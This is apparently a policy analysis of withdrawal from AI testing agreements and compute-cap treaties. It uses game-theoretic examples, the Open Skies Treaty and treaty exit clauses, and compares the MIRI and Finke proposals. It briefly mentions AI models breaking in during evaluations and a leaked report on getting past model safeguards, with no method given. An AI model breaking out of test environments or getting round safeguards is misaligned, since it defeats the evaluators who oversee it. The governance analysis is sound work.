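When a developer leaves, the remaining developers' test results stay valid but become harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator gives four developers' models the same hacking test, and they score 62%, 55%, 48% and 40%. If the top scorer leaves, the highest score in the evaluator's next report drops to 55%, although no model has become less dangerous. A government that uses these reports to decide how urgently hospitals and banks must improve their defences could easily mistake the drop for a reduction in danger.

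The old score also stops being comparable when evaluators replace the test, as they do once models start to solve nearly every task. If the developer returned a year later, its 62% would mean little beside scores on a new test. The evaluator could give the new test to the old model, but only if the developer had kept that version and could prove it was the same one. A commitment made before the developer left would provide that proof.

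Access to several developers also helps evaluators find the cause of an incident. Because Irregular had tested both Anthropic's and Meta's models, it could recognise in 2026 that their break-ins involved the same fault in its test environment. An evaluator that knew only Anthropic's case might have blamed the model alone.

The evaluator can restore part of the comparison by testing public models. To be fair, it would have to test every developer's public version under the same conditions, even if some developers still give it access to earlier versions without safeguards. It could publish the results from those earlier versions separately, but it would have no equivalent results for the developer that withdrew.

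## How withdrawal changes the behaviour of those who remain

When a party withdraws, the remaining parties have to judge whether it had something to hide and decide whether to keep their own promises. An attack makes it harder to tell whether the party had something to hide, because honest parties might leave after one too. When a member leaves a treaty or international organisation, most other members stay, though they cooperate somewhat less with the one that left. AI arrangements may be more fragile, because they have few parties and some developers have tied their safety commitments to what their rivals do.

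### What a withdrawal reveals

Suppose the parties to an inspection agreement believe each member has a 10% chance of hiding a forbidden project. In calm times, a member with such a project (a "hider") has a 50% chance of leaving, and an honest member has a 2% chance. A hostile incident gives honest members a good reason to leave, and the chances rise to 80% for hiders and 40% for honest members. The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 members.

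| | Calm times | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders who leave, out of 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Honest members who leave, out of 900 | 18 | 360 |
| Chance that a member who leaves is a hider | 74% | 18% |
| Chance that a member who stays is a hider | 5% | 4% |

When a member leaves in calm times, the others' suspicion that it is hiding something rises from 10% to 74%, because 50 of every 68 members that leave are hiders. After an incident, suspicion rises only to 18% (80 of 440). Leaving is much weaker evidence then because hiders are only twice as likely as honest members to leave, compared with 25 times as likely in calm times. Even if every hider left after the incident, suspicion would rise only to about 22%. A hider that can choose when to leave therefore has an incentive to wait for an incident or exaggerate a small one.

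The remaining parties can learn more from what the departed party does next. Suppose they offer it a new inspector who had no connection with the incident, and that 70% of honest leavers would accept but only 20% of those with something to hide. A refusal would raise their estimate of the chance that the party is hiding something from 18% to about 37%, while an acceptance would lower it to about 6%. The offer is useful only if an honest party could safely accept it, because honest parties would also refuse an inspector who used the same insecure network as the old one.

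This example assumes that members leave either to hide something or because of the incident, but states often have another motive. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) concludes that governments usually withdraw, or threaten to, to bargain for changes. By some counts, they never carry out about 90% of their threats. A withdrawal may therefore show only that a member is dissatisfied.

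### Restraint when cheating takes longer to detect

The other parties' restraint also depends on how quickly they could detect cheating. Political scientists often model security agreements as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

Suppose two states promise not to train AI models above a certain size. In each period, a state receives T if it cheats alone, R if both keep the promise and P if both cheat, with T > R > P. If one state cheats, the other discovers it after k periods and responds by cheating forever. Each state values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

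A state that keeps its promise receives R in every period, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat receives T for k periods and P from then on, worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good if:

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the other state detects cheating after one period, δ must be at least 0.5. If detection takes six periods, δ must be at least about 0.89, so only a much more patient state would keep its promise. With monthly periods, a state with δ = 0.8 would keep its promise if detection took three months (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) but cheat if it took six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

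A withdrawal can slow detection even among the parties that stay, if the departed party supplied inspectors or equipment. It can also make restraint less rewarding, because the remaining parties hold back while a rival outside the agreement does not. If R fell from 3 to 2 in the example, δ would have to be at least 0.75 if detection took one period and about 0.95 if it took six.

The model leaves out several things that matter for AI:

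- Payoffs stay the same in every period. In AI, six months of secret training might give the cheat a lasting lead, so later retaliation would hurt it less than the model assumes.
- Detection is certain after k periods, and there are no false alarms. In practice a mistaken accusation could end an agreement that everyone was keeping.
- The injured state never forgives. Real governments often negotiate a return to cooperation, which saves agreements but also makes cheating less costly.
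- Only two states play, and nobody else reacts. Finke expects damage to a state's reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply with an AI agreement if they cannot shut down one another's AI development.

The condition also shows only that restraint can last. Two states that both expect the other to cheat will cheat, however patient they are.

### Russia and the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty shows how one powerful member's exit can lead to another's, though no attack prompted either. The treaty, in force since 2002, let its 34 parties make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. The United States announced in May 2020 that it would withdraw. Eleven European states said they would continue to implement the treaty, according to Riddle, and Russia at first waited to see what would happen.

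The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies on 22 November 2020. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but American allies could still fly over Russia and might pass on what they saw. Russia therefore asked the remaining parties for legally binding promises not to share data from these flights with the United States, and not to close off areas around American bases in Europe. Graef recounts in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia submitted a draft decision on 11 December for discussion at a meeting in January. On 22 December it demanded acceptance by 1 January instead. Sixteen European states refused but offered to keep talking. Russia announced on 15 January 2021 that it was starting to withdraw, and left on 18 December that year.

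Some evidence supports Russia's claim that it was reacting to the American exit from the Open Skies Treaty. Russia said it might change course if the United States returned, and it gave formal notice only after the Biden administration refused to rejoin in May. *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer, 2021) reports that the State Department blamed this refusal on Russia's failure to comply with the treaty. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad and near two breakaway regions of Georgia, but denied breaking the rules.

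Other evidence suggests that Russia wanted an excuse to leave. It gave the Europeans ten days to accept demands that the parties were due to discuss in January, and said it would not agree to any special procedure to ease the United States' return. It had also stopped its own flights and imposed quarantine rules that in effect prevented other countries' inspectors from flying on time. Whatever Russia's real motive was, the American exit gave it a plausible reason to leave, just as an incident gives the hider one in the example above.

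The case fits the part of the game about the rewards of restraint better than the part about detection. Russia complained that restraint had become less rewarding, since it would still have to admit flights while the United States no longer did and perhaps kept the information. Slower detection played little part in its argument. A developer might make a similar complaint if a rival left a testing arrangement, especially if the evaluators still had contacts at the rival and could pass the developer's secrets to them.

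Only Russia followed the United States out of the Open Skies Treaty by the end of 2021. The other 32 parties pledged to continue, but the treaty had lost much of its use. Almost a third of all past flights, and more than half of Canada's, had been over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members did not fly over one another. At the end of the year the parties still had not agreed how to share out flights for 2022, and Sweden had decided to stop leasing its observation aircraft to others.

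### What studies of exit have found

Large studies suggest that exits rarely spread. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals from treaty-based international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Most involved a single state with its own complaint. In about half the cases, the state later rejoined.

The exception is the departure of a powerful state. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other states left over the next five years. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that such a cluster does not prove that one exit caused the others, because several states may have the same grievance. For example, several states left the International Whaling Commission because they objected to its 1982 decision to ban commercial whaling, not because they were following a leader. Seeing a member harmed by its exit can also discourage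 other states from leaving.

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examines whether leaving a treaty damages a state's later relations, using 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations from 1945 to 2010. It focuses on 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty on its own. For each case, it compares how often remaining members and similar non-members joined other treaties that the departing state already belonged to, before and after it left.

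Over the seven years after an exit, remaining members joined 7.9% fewer such treaties relative to non-members, whose behaviour did not change. The gap was 5.3% after one year and 9.8% after four. A typical treaty had about 25 members, which together would have made about 368 such ratifications over seven years without the exit. Schmidt estimates that they made about 29 fewer.

This result fits poorly with the common view that leaving a treaty gives a state a general reputation for unreliability. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* that withdrawal harms a state's reputation because other actors treat membership as a credible commitment. If that were the whole explanation, non-members should have become more cautious too, since withdrawals are public. Schmidt thinks members react more strongly because they had shared the commitment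 and are harmed by its loss. If AI arrangements work the same way, a developer that stopped working with UK AISI would damage its relations with the institute and its partners more than with governments that had never tested its models.

The study provides only weak evidence about security agreements, because only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. Exits from economic or security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, but exits from environmental and human rights treaties did not. The UN register mostly records lawful exits and omits states that stop complying, so it provides little evidence about members that quietly reduce access. The result also may not apply to developers, because they are not states.

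### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have written conditions about their rivals into their safety policies. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive justified the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

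Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect that month, still commits the company to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which at that time meant ones that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
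- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The second commitment could lapse because a single competitor stopped outside testing. Suppose Larkfield has such a model and stops giving its evaluators access after a theft. Its safeguards may be as good as before, but Anthropic would probably no longer have strong evidence of that. Anthropic would then be free to proceed with weaker safeguards than its other competitors.

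Anthropic has also limited its own freedom. If it justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with its rivals', it must publish an analysis of those rivals. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations. Anthropic would still make that decision itself, but the commitment makes the company less likely to treat a rival's withdrawal as a reason to relax its own precautions.

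By contrast, OpenAI's clause of April 2025 said the company might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and find that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. The requirements it could adjust included important ones, such as the rule in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) against releasing a model with "High" hacking ability until its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

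A rival's secrecy would therefore have opposite effects under the two policies. Anthropic has committed to match its rivals only if it has evidence that they are careful, so secrecy weakens that commitment. OpenAI could relax its requirements only if it had evidence that a rival was careless, so secrecy should have kept those requirements in place. OpenAI's rule is better suited to a world where developers may shut out evaluators, provided the company applies it honestly. Evaluators could also test a released system from outside, which would give OpenAI some of the evidence it needed.

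Both policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own conditions. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026. No rival's withdrawal has tested either clause, since no developer is publicly known to have left a testing arrangement outright after that year's incidents. The clauses are therefore better evidence of how the two companies expected to react than of how they would actually react.

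### What the remaining parties can do

A withdrawal announcement often starts a waiting period, which leaves time to bargain. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates mail between countries. It negotiated lower costs for itself and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. Such concessions may encourage other members to threaten to leave too, so von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend regular reviews in which all members raise their complaints together.

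If bargaining fails, the remaining parties can continue as before. This is easiest when they benefit from the arrangement whatever the departed party does. For example, a developer still learns about its own model's weaknesses from an evaluator after a rival has left. A limit on training is harder to maintain, because the rival can overtake everyone who still observes it.

Parties that cannot accept this disadvantage may reduce their own commitments. If they do, they would do better to raise the limit than to end inspections. In the game, ending inspections slows detection for every remaining pair, so even parties that wanted to keep their promises would have less reason to trust the rest. A higher limit with inspections would at least let them see whether anyone was exceeding it.

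Sanctions could discourage a party with something to hide from using an incident as an excuse to withdraw. Remaining members sometimes want to punish even a departure they expected. When France left NATO's agreement on the status of forces in 1966, the other members already knew of its intentions but still reacted angrily and tried to punish it, according to Schmidt.

After an incident, though, sanctions would often punish honest members. In the signalling example, 360 of the 440 members that left were honest, so about 82% of those punished by automatic sanctions would be honest. If the remaining members punished only those that refused a new inspector, the share would still be more than 60%. Sanctions would be easier to justify if they followed independent evidence of cheating, or if the parties had agreed in advance which offers a departing member must accept.

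The remaining parties can also try to replace lost access, for example with satellite images, chip-sale records and tests of public models. Under the Open Skies Treaty, Graef expected Western countries to shift their flights to Belarus and Ukraine, and perhaps to Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. New German and Romanian aircraft might also replace Sweden's. These changes could keep the treaty working, but they could not restore the view of Russian bases that had been its main attraction for NATO members.

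### Whether a smaller group can trust itself more

A departure may make the remaining group more united. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states that leave international organisations tend to want different policies from the other members. Those that stay may therefore agree more easily. The two researchers suggest that governments might not have been able to conclude the recent Pandemic Treaty if the United States had still been part of the negotiations. Schmidt (2024) likewise argues in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty, but hinders negotiations with the departed state on other subjects.

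Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 organisations and found that withdrawals generally did not lead to an organisation's death, though the departure of founding members could hasten it. Organisations seemed more likely to survive when an economically powerful state left, often because the organisation reformed or the state returned. An organisation that survives may still be less useful than before, as happened with Open Skies.

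The signalling example gives another reason for greater trust. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of hiding something. The chance that at least one is doing so is about 41%. An incident then gives all five a reason to leave, but only one does. Each developer that stays now has about a 4% chance of hiding something, so the chance that at least one of the remaining four is doing so falls to about 14%.

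A developer's decision to stay suggests that it has nothing to hide only if staying would be difficult for a developer that is hiding something. If a developer can remain a signatory while giving evaluators late or limited access, it has little reason to leave, and its continued membership proves almost nothing. The other signatories would have to look at what access it still provides.

Even if the remaining members had good reason to trust one another more, the danger from the party outside the group would not decrease. NATO members already trusted one another enough not to use Open Skies flights among themselves, and the flights they lost were those over Russia. If one of the few leading AI developers withdrew, the others might share information more freely, but they would know less about the rival most likely to make them abandon their own restraint.

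## Exit terms proposed for AI agreements

Negotiators can decide in advance how a member may leave an agreement, so that nobody has to improvise after an attack. Two published proposals for a treaty limiting AI training include such terms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, would make withdrawal slow and burdensome, while Lennart Finke would make it fairly quick. Neither designed the exit terms specifically for a hostile incident. After a leak or a theft, briefly suspending the affected inspections would usually serve everyone better than either kind of withdrawal.

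### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty of November 2025 has no end date. Article XV contains a supreme-interests withdrawal clause like those in nuclear treaties, but it requires 12 months' notice. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it does not require a departing state to describe the events that led it to leave.

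The state must spend those 12 months making itself unable to build dangerous AI. Under supervision, it must give up or permanently disable every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and its equipment for making advanced chips. Anything it gives up must go to a place outside its territory that the treaty's Executive Council approves. The council's initial members would be the United States and China.

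Scher and colleagues want a barrier to withdrawal because if one state left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. They acknowledge finding little precedent for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty one year, and neither makes a departing state surrender equipment.

A state that had left would still be exposed to what the draft calls "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, a party may sabotage, seize or bomb that state's AI hardware, normally after trying sanctions and other measures. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea, imposed after it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Council's power to sanction any state comes from the UN Charter, whereas a treaty generally cannot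 bind a state that has left it. The draft's parties promise not to retaliate against protective actions. A former party would no longer be bound by that promise, and any state that bombed it would have to justify the attack under the general law of self-defence.

A protective action could also be the hostile incident that makes a state want to leave, for example if one party sabotages another's data centre and calls it a protective action. The victim can complain to the Executive Council, which reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate, but the United States and China sit on the council and either could be the attacker. The victim could also give notice of withdrawal, but it would then have to surrender its remaining chips. A government that has just been attacked is unlikely to accept that, so it would probably stay in the treaty and obstruct inspections.

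### Finke's proposal

In July 2026, Finke proposed a five-year treaty that would cap the computing power used to train an AI model. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The proposal does not require a withdrawing member to give up any chips.

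The four-month notice period is based on an estimate of how fast an outsider could catch up. Finke imagines a state outside the treaty that has acquired enough chips to train a model at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members need to be free of the cap by the time the data centre is finished, or that state might overtake them. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would leave the treaty at about the time the data centre opened.

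The notice period depends heavily on which data centre is assumed. Finke also cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt site, which would have produced the same notice period as the MIRI draft. A lower cap would shorten the period, because the outsider would need a smaller building. MIRI's cap is so low that 10,000 chips could reach it in about three days, so an outsider might need much less than four months to prepare a site.

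Finke acknowledges that construction could become faster, and that the calculation assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's expansion. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would omit the withdrawal clause. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. But that treaty did allow members to leave from the end of 1936, with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone.

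MIRI's notice period gives the other parties time to disarm the state that is leaving, while Finke's is the longest that a member can safely wait to leave. Withdrawing under either one would not quickly remove an inspector who was leaking information.

### Whether leaving should be hard or easy

Finke's four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile of those in the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied in *Exit, No Exit*, so roughly 70% of those agreements make a departing state wait longer. Six and twelve months are the most common periods, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) report in *Exit Clauses* that more than half of the treaties in a later sample by Koremenos depart from the Vienna Convention's twelve-month default.

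Koremenos and Nau found that notice periods tend to be longer where there is an "enforcement problem", meaning that each member would gain by cheating while the others complied. A cap on AI training fits that description, so their finding suggests that negotiators would normally choose a longer period than Finke's.

They also found that some treaties have a waiting period during which no member may give notice of withdrawal, and that these periods are more common where governments fear that they or their successors will change their minds. The Paris Agreement on climate change has a three-year waiting period followed by a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until November 2020, and it rejoined 107 days later under President Biden. The waiting period had expired by the time Trump gave notice again in January 2025,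 so the second exit took only a year. Neither AI proposal includes a waiting period. A waiting period would stop a new government from leaving on impulse, but it would also prevent a state that came under attack in the treaty's first years from leaving.

The main argument for making exit hard is that members would otherwise leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance became inconvenient. Helfer adds that states that expect their partners to leave have less reason to invest in complying themselves.

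Those who favour easier exit answer that states will not join a treaty they cannot leave, or will break it secretly once it becomes too burdensome. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is an extreme case of restricted exit. It requires 12 months' notice, and a state in an armed conflict when the notice expires stays bound until the conflict ends. A state under attack therefore finds it hardest to leave. No nuclear-armed state has signed, but this is weak evidence about exit terms, since those states object to the ban itself. The Washington Naval Treaty instead let a member at war suspend most of its duties until the fighting ended.

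Some evidence suggests that long notice periods do not deter states from signing agreements. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, analysed 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. States may accept long periods because they also protect against a partner's sudden departure. But few of the agreements had long periods, and waiting an extra year to leave an environmental treaty does a state little harm, whereas a state that left under the MIRI draft would lose its data centres.

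Peacock and colleagues also found that states prefer exit clauses like those they have already signed. This counts for the supreme-interests clause, which arms-control negotiators know well, and against an unfamiliar duty to surrender chips.

Supporters of easy exit can point out that states rarely withdraw from treaties, even though most exit clauses don't require a reason. By Helfer's count, states had withdrawn from only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. Few of those treaties restricted a technology that might give one country a decisive lead, so the rate could be much higher for AI.

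An escape clause lets a member temporarily suspend some duties without leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner modelled such clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. In their model, governments repeatedly set trade barriers while facing unpredictable political pressure at home. A government under unusual pressure may suspend its commitments for a while if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. Governments suspend their duties all the time if the penalty is too low, and break the agreement instead if it is too high. With a suitable penalty, agreements are easier to reach and last longer.

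Governments used the main escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Compensation and retaliation were supposed to deter abuse of the clause, but Helfer cites research by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc showing that they came to play only a trivial role. Trade rules relied increasingly on proof instead. A government had to show that it faced the circumstances named in the rules, and others could challenge its claim, as they did when the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002.

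For AI, this suggests that a party should have to prove that an incident happened and which inspections it compromised. Proof matters more here than in trade because a forbidden training run can't be undone, whereas a government can compensate exporters for a temporary tariff. An escape clause should therefore allow a party to suspend certain inspections but never the cap on training.

### Suspending one channel for a limited time

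An agreement could let a party withdraw from only the arrangement that an incident has compromised. If an evaluator leaked test results, for example, the party could end that evaluator's access but would continue to accept chip counts and report accidents. A treaty would have to expressly allow this, because the general law of treaties does not normally let a state choose which duties to suspend.

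A party with something to hide could abuse this by claiming that the most revealing channel was compromised. Negotiators could reduce the danger by requiring the party to admit a replacement evaluator within two weeks, for example. Developers could adopt this design most easily, since they usually have a separate contract with each evaluator. It could also work for states if the treaty provided for several kinds of inspection, so that losing one would still leave others that revealed something useful.

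The suspension could also end automatically, say after 90 days. To keep evaluators out longer, the party would have to openly refuse them access or ask for an extension, whereas without a time limit it could ignore their requests to return.

Human rights treaties show the value and weakness of time limits. Many have clauses that let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency. Helfer describes a study of suspensions between 1976 and 2007, which found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use these clauses. They generally stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments that courts and voters could not hold to account generally gave no such information and kept suspensions in place for years. A time limit in a treaty may therefore have the least effect on the governments that most need restraining. A developer is easier than a government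 to hold to a time limit, provided the limit is in a binding contract or statute.

A party could also get around the limit by declaring a new incident every 90 days, so the agreement would need a yearly maximum. Automatic resumption would also give evaluators less reason to pay for repairs, because they would be certain of readmission. The agreement could let an independent investigator extend the suspension if the evaluator had not fixed the leak.

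### Investigating the incident and keeping records

An independent investigation would help the other parties distinguish a victim from a party looking for an excuse. It has to be quick because the suspension continues in the meantime. The MIRI draft gives a state that receives a complaint 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation. The draft also requires a state to open a suspicious site within 24 hours to inspectors whom both it and its accuser have approved.

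The Executive Council must agree to each of these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. An inquiry into a leak could use the same deadlines and choose inspectors the same way without giving anyone a veto. The parties would have to approve the possible inspectors beforehand, since a party responsible for a leak could otherwise object to every candidate. The victim could also abuse the process by withholding evidence and then complaining that the inquiry had proved nothing.

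The draft also requires its technical body to pass everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. This would make a leaked inspection report harder to trace, because investigators would have at least three organisations to examine.

Investigations suit developers as well as states. Anthropic has already accepted an investigation by METR, though it concerned break-ins by Anthropic's own models. A developer might be more reluctant to accept one after a theft, because the investigators would need to see the secrets the thieves wanted.

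The agreement could also require a party that suspends inspections to keep its training logs and old model versions, and to publish cryptographic commitments to them, so that evaluators can check them later. Investment treaties are a precedent for duties that continue after a state leaves. Helfer notes that many protect existing investments for another ten to twenty years.

A dishonest party might claim that the attackers had destroyed its records. Published cryptographic commitments would at least prove that the records had existed. The archive would attract thieves, so the party should keep it encrypted and under its own control, and give outsiders only the commitments. Developers and states could accept such a duty, but states would probably insist on excluding military records.

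### Announcing that access has ended

Treaties usually require a state to notify the other parties when it leaves, so a new duty of public notice would matter mainly for developers. The rule for financial auditors in the United States could serve as a model. The developer and the evaluator would each have four business days after testing ends to publish the end date and who ended it, but they would not have to give reasons. Non-disclosure agreements would need an exception for the notice.

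A notice rule would miss most withdrawals if it covered only formal termination. It could also require notice if an evaluator still lacks the access it had to earlier versions 30 days after a model's release. Governments could apply the same test to their own institutes, which may be reluctant to admit that a developer has denied them access.

Either side could use the notice to pressure or discredit the other. An evaluator might threaten to publish one during a dispute over fees, and a developer might time its notice to suggest that the evaluator had caused a leak. If both had to publish on the same day, neither could shape public opinion before the other had given its account.

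### Making testers more secure

Better security for evaluators would prevent some incidents and make others easier to investigate. An evaluator could access a model through a monitored connection instead of holding its own copy. It could also give each recipient of a sensitive report a slightly different version, so that investigators could trace a leaked copy to its recipient. The developer could then exclude that person or organisation and keep working with the rest.

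A developer could use security standards to keep out evaluators it disliked, by demanding equipment that only large firms can afford. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the standards, and a public fund could help small evaluators meet them. States would need similar rules for inspectors. Scher and colleagues mention that International Atomic Energy Agency staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Such penalties would deter an inspector who wanted to sell a secret but would do little against an intelligence service that hacked the inspectors' computers.

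### Chips that need other parties' approval

Scher and colleagues suggest stronger barriers that they left out of their draft. In one, manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip that would disable it unless several parties regularly renewed its licence. If a state withdrew, the others could refuse to renew the licences for its chips. This would take days, whereas the draft's own method depends on the departing state cooperating for a year.

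After an attack, the victim would depend on the other parties, possibly including the attacker, to keep its computers running. How easily the attacker could shut them down depends on how many approvals each chip needs. If a treaty had ten members and every chip needed approval from all of them, the attacker alone could shut down the victim's data centres. If a chip needed only six approvals and the victim approved its own, a shutdown would require at least five of the other nine members to refuse approval.

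A majority could still threaten to withhold licences to win an unrelated dispute, and hackers could cause a shutdown that nobody had decided on by blocking renewals. Chips made before the locks existed would keep working. The scheme suits states limited to a small amount of unlocked computing. It would be disproportionate for a developer's voluntary testing agreement, because a company would be unlikely to volunteer if withdrawing could disable its business.

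Scher and colleagues mention two alternatives. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, but neither could reverse a mistaken shutdown. Parties could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the treaty. This would give the host governments leverage, and the owner would have to trust them to protect the sites from attack.

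### One leak under three designs

Suppose a fictional state, Averland, has a treaty with nine other states that caps AI training. The treaty's technical body sends an evaluator to test Averland's models. On 5 June, Averland learns that one of the evaluator's employees has given a foreign company a report on how to get past a model's safeguards, and it acts the same day. The table shows what would happen under Finke's terms, under MIRI's terms, and under terms that suspend the compromised channel for 90 days and require Averland to admit a replacement within two weeks.

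| | Withdrawal on 4 months' notice | Withdrawal on 12 months' notice | Limited suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's access ends | On 5 October, unless the parties agree to replace it sooner | On 5 June of the next year, unless the technical body replaces it sooner | On 5 June, until 3 September at the earliest |
| Other inspections | End on 5 October | Continue until the next June | Continue |
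| Averland's large chip clusters | Averland keeps them | Averland gives them up or disables them | Averland keeps them |
| The cap on training | Ends for Averland on 5 October | Ends for Averland the next June, when it has no large clusters left | Stays in force |
| What Averland gains if it staged the leak | Freedom from the cap after four months | Very little | Up to two weeks without an evaluator |

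Under either withdrawal design, the organisation that leaked the report could keep its access for months. Averland would be tempted to bar it immediately, which would probably breach the treaty. Averland would be unlikely to give notice under MIRI's terms, because it would lose far more by surrendering its chips than it had lost through the leak. It would do better to complain, because the draft lets the technical body use different checks at different sites, so that body could replace the evaluator without anyone leaving the treaty.

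Under limited suspension, Averland can exclude the evaluator at once, and a replacement arrives by 19 June. If investigators find that the employee acted alone and that the evaluator has tightened its security, the original evaluator returns on 3 September. Averland gains almost nothing by inventing or exaggerating a leak, because the chip counts continue throughout and the tests resume within two weeks.

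Limited suspension would not be enough if another member's government had ordered the leak to prepare an attack. Averland might reasonably want to leave the treaty, because a new evaluator would not remove that danger. The agreement would still need a withdrawal clause, but its notice period could be longer than Finke's, because a victim could get rid of a leaking evaluator without withdrawing.

If the party were a developer such as Larkfield, it could simply cancel the evaluator's login on 5 June under any of the three designs. A limited-suspension clause would matter to Larkfield mainly because it would require the company to admit a replacement by 19 June and restore access in September.
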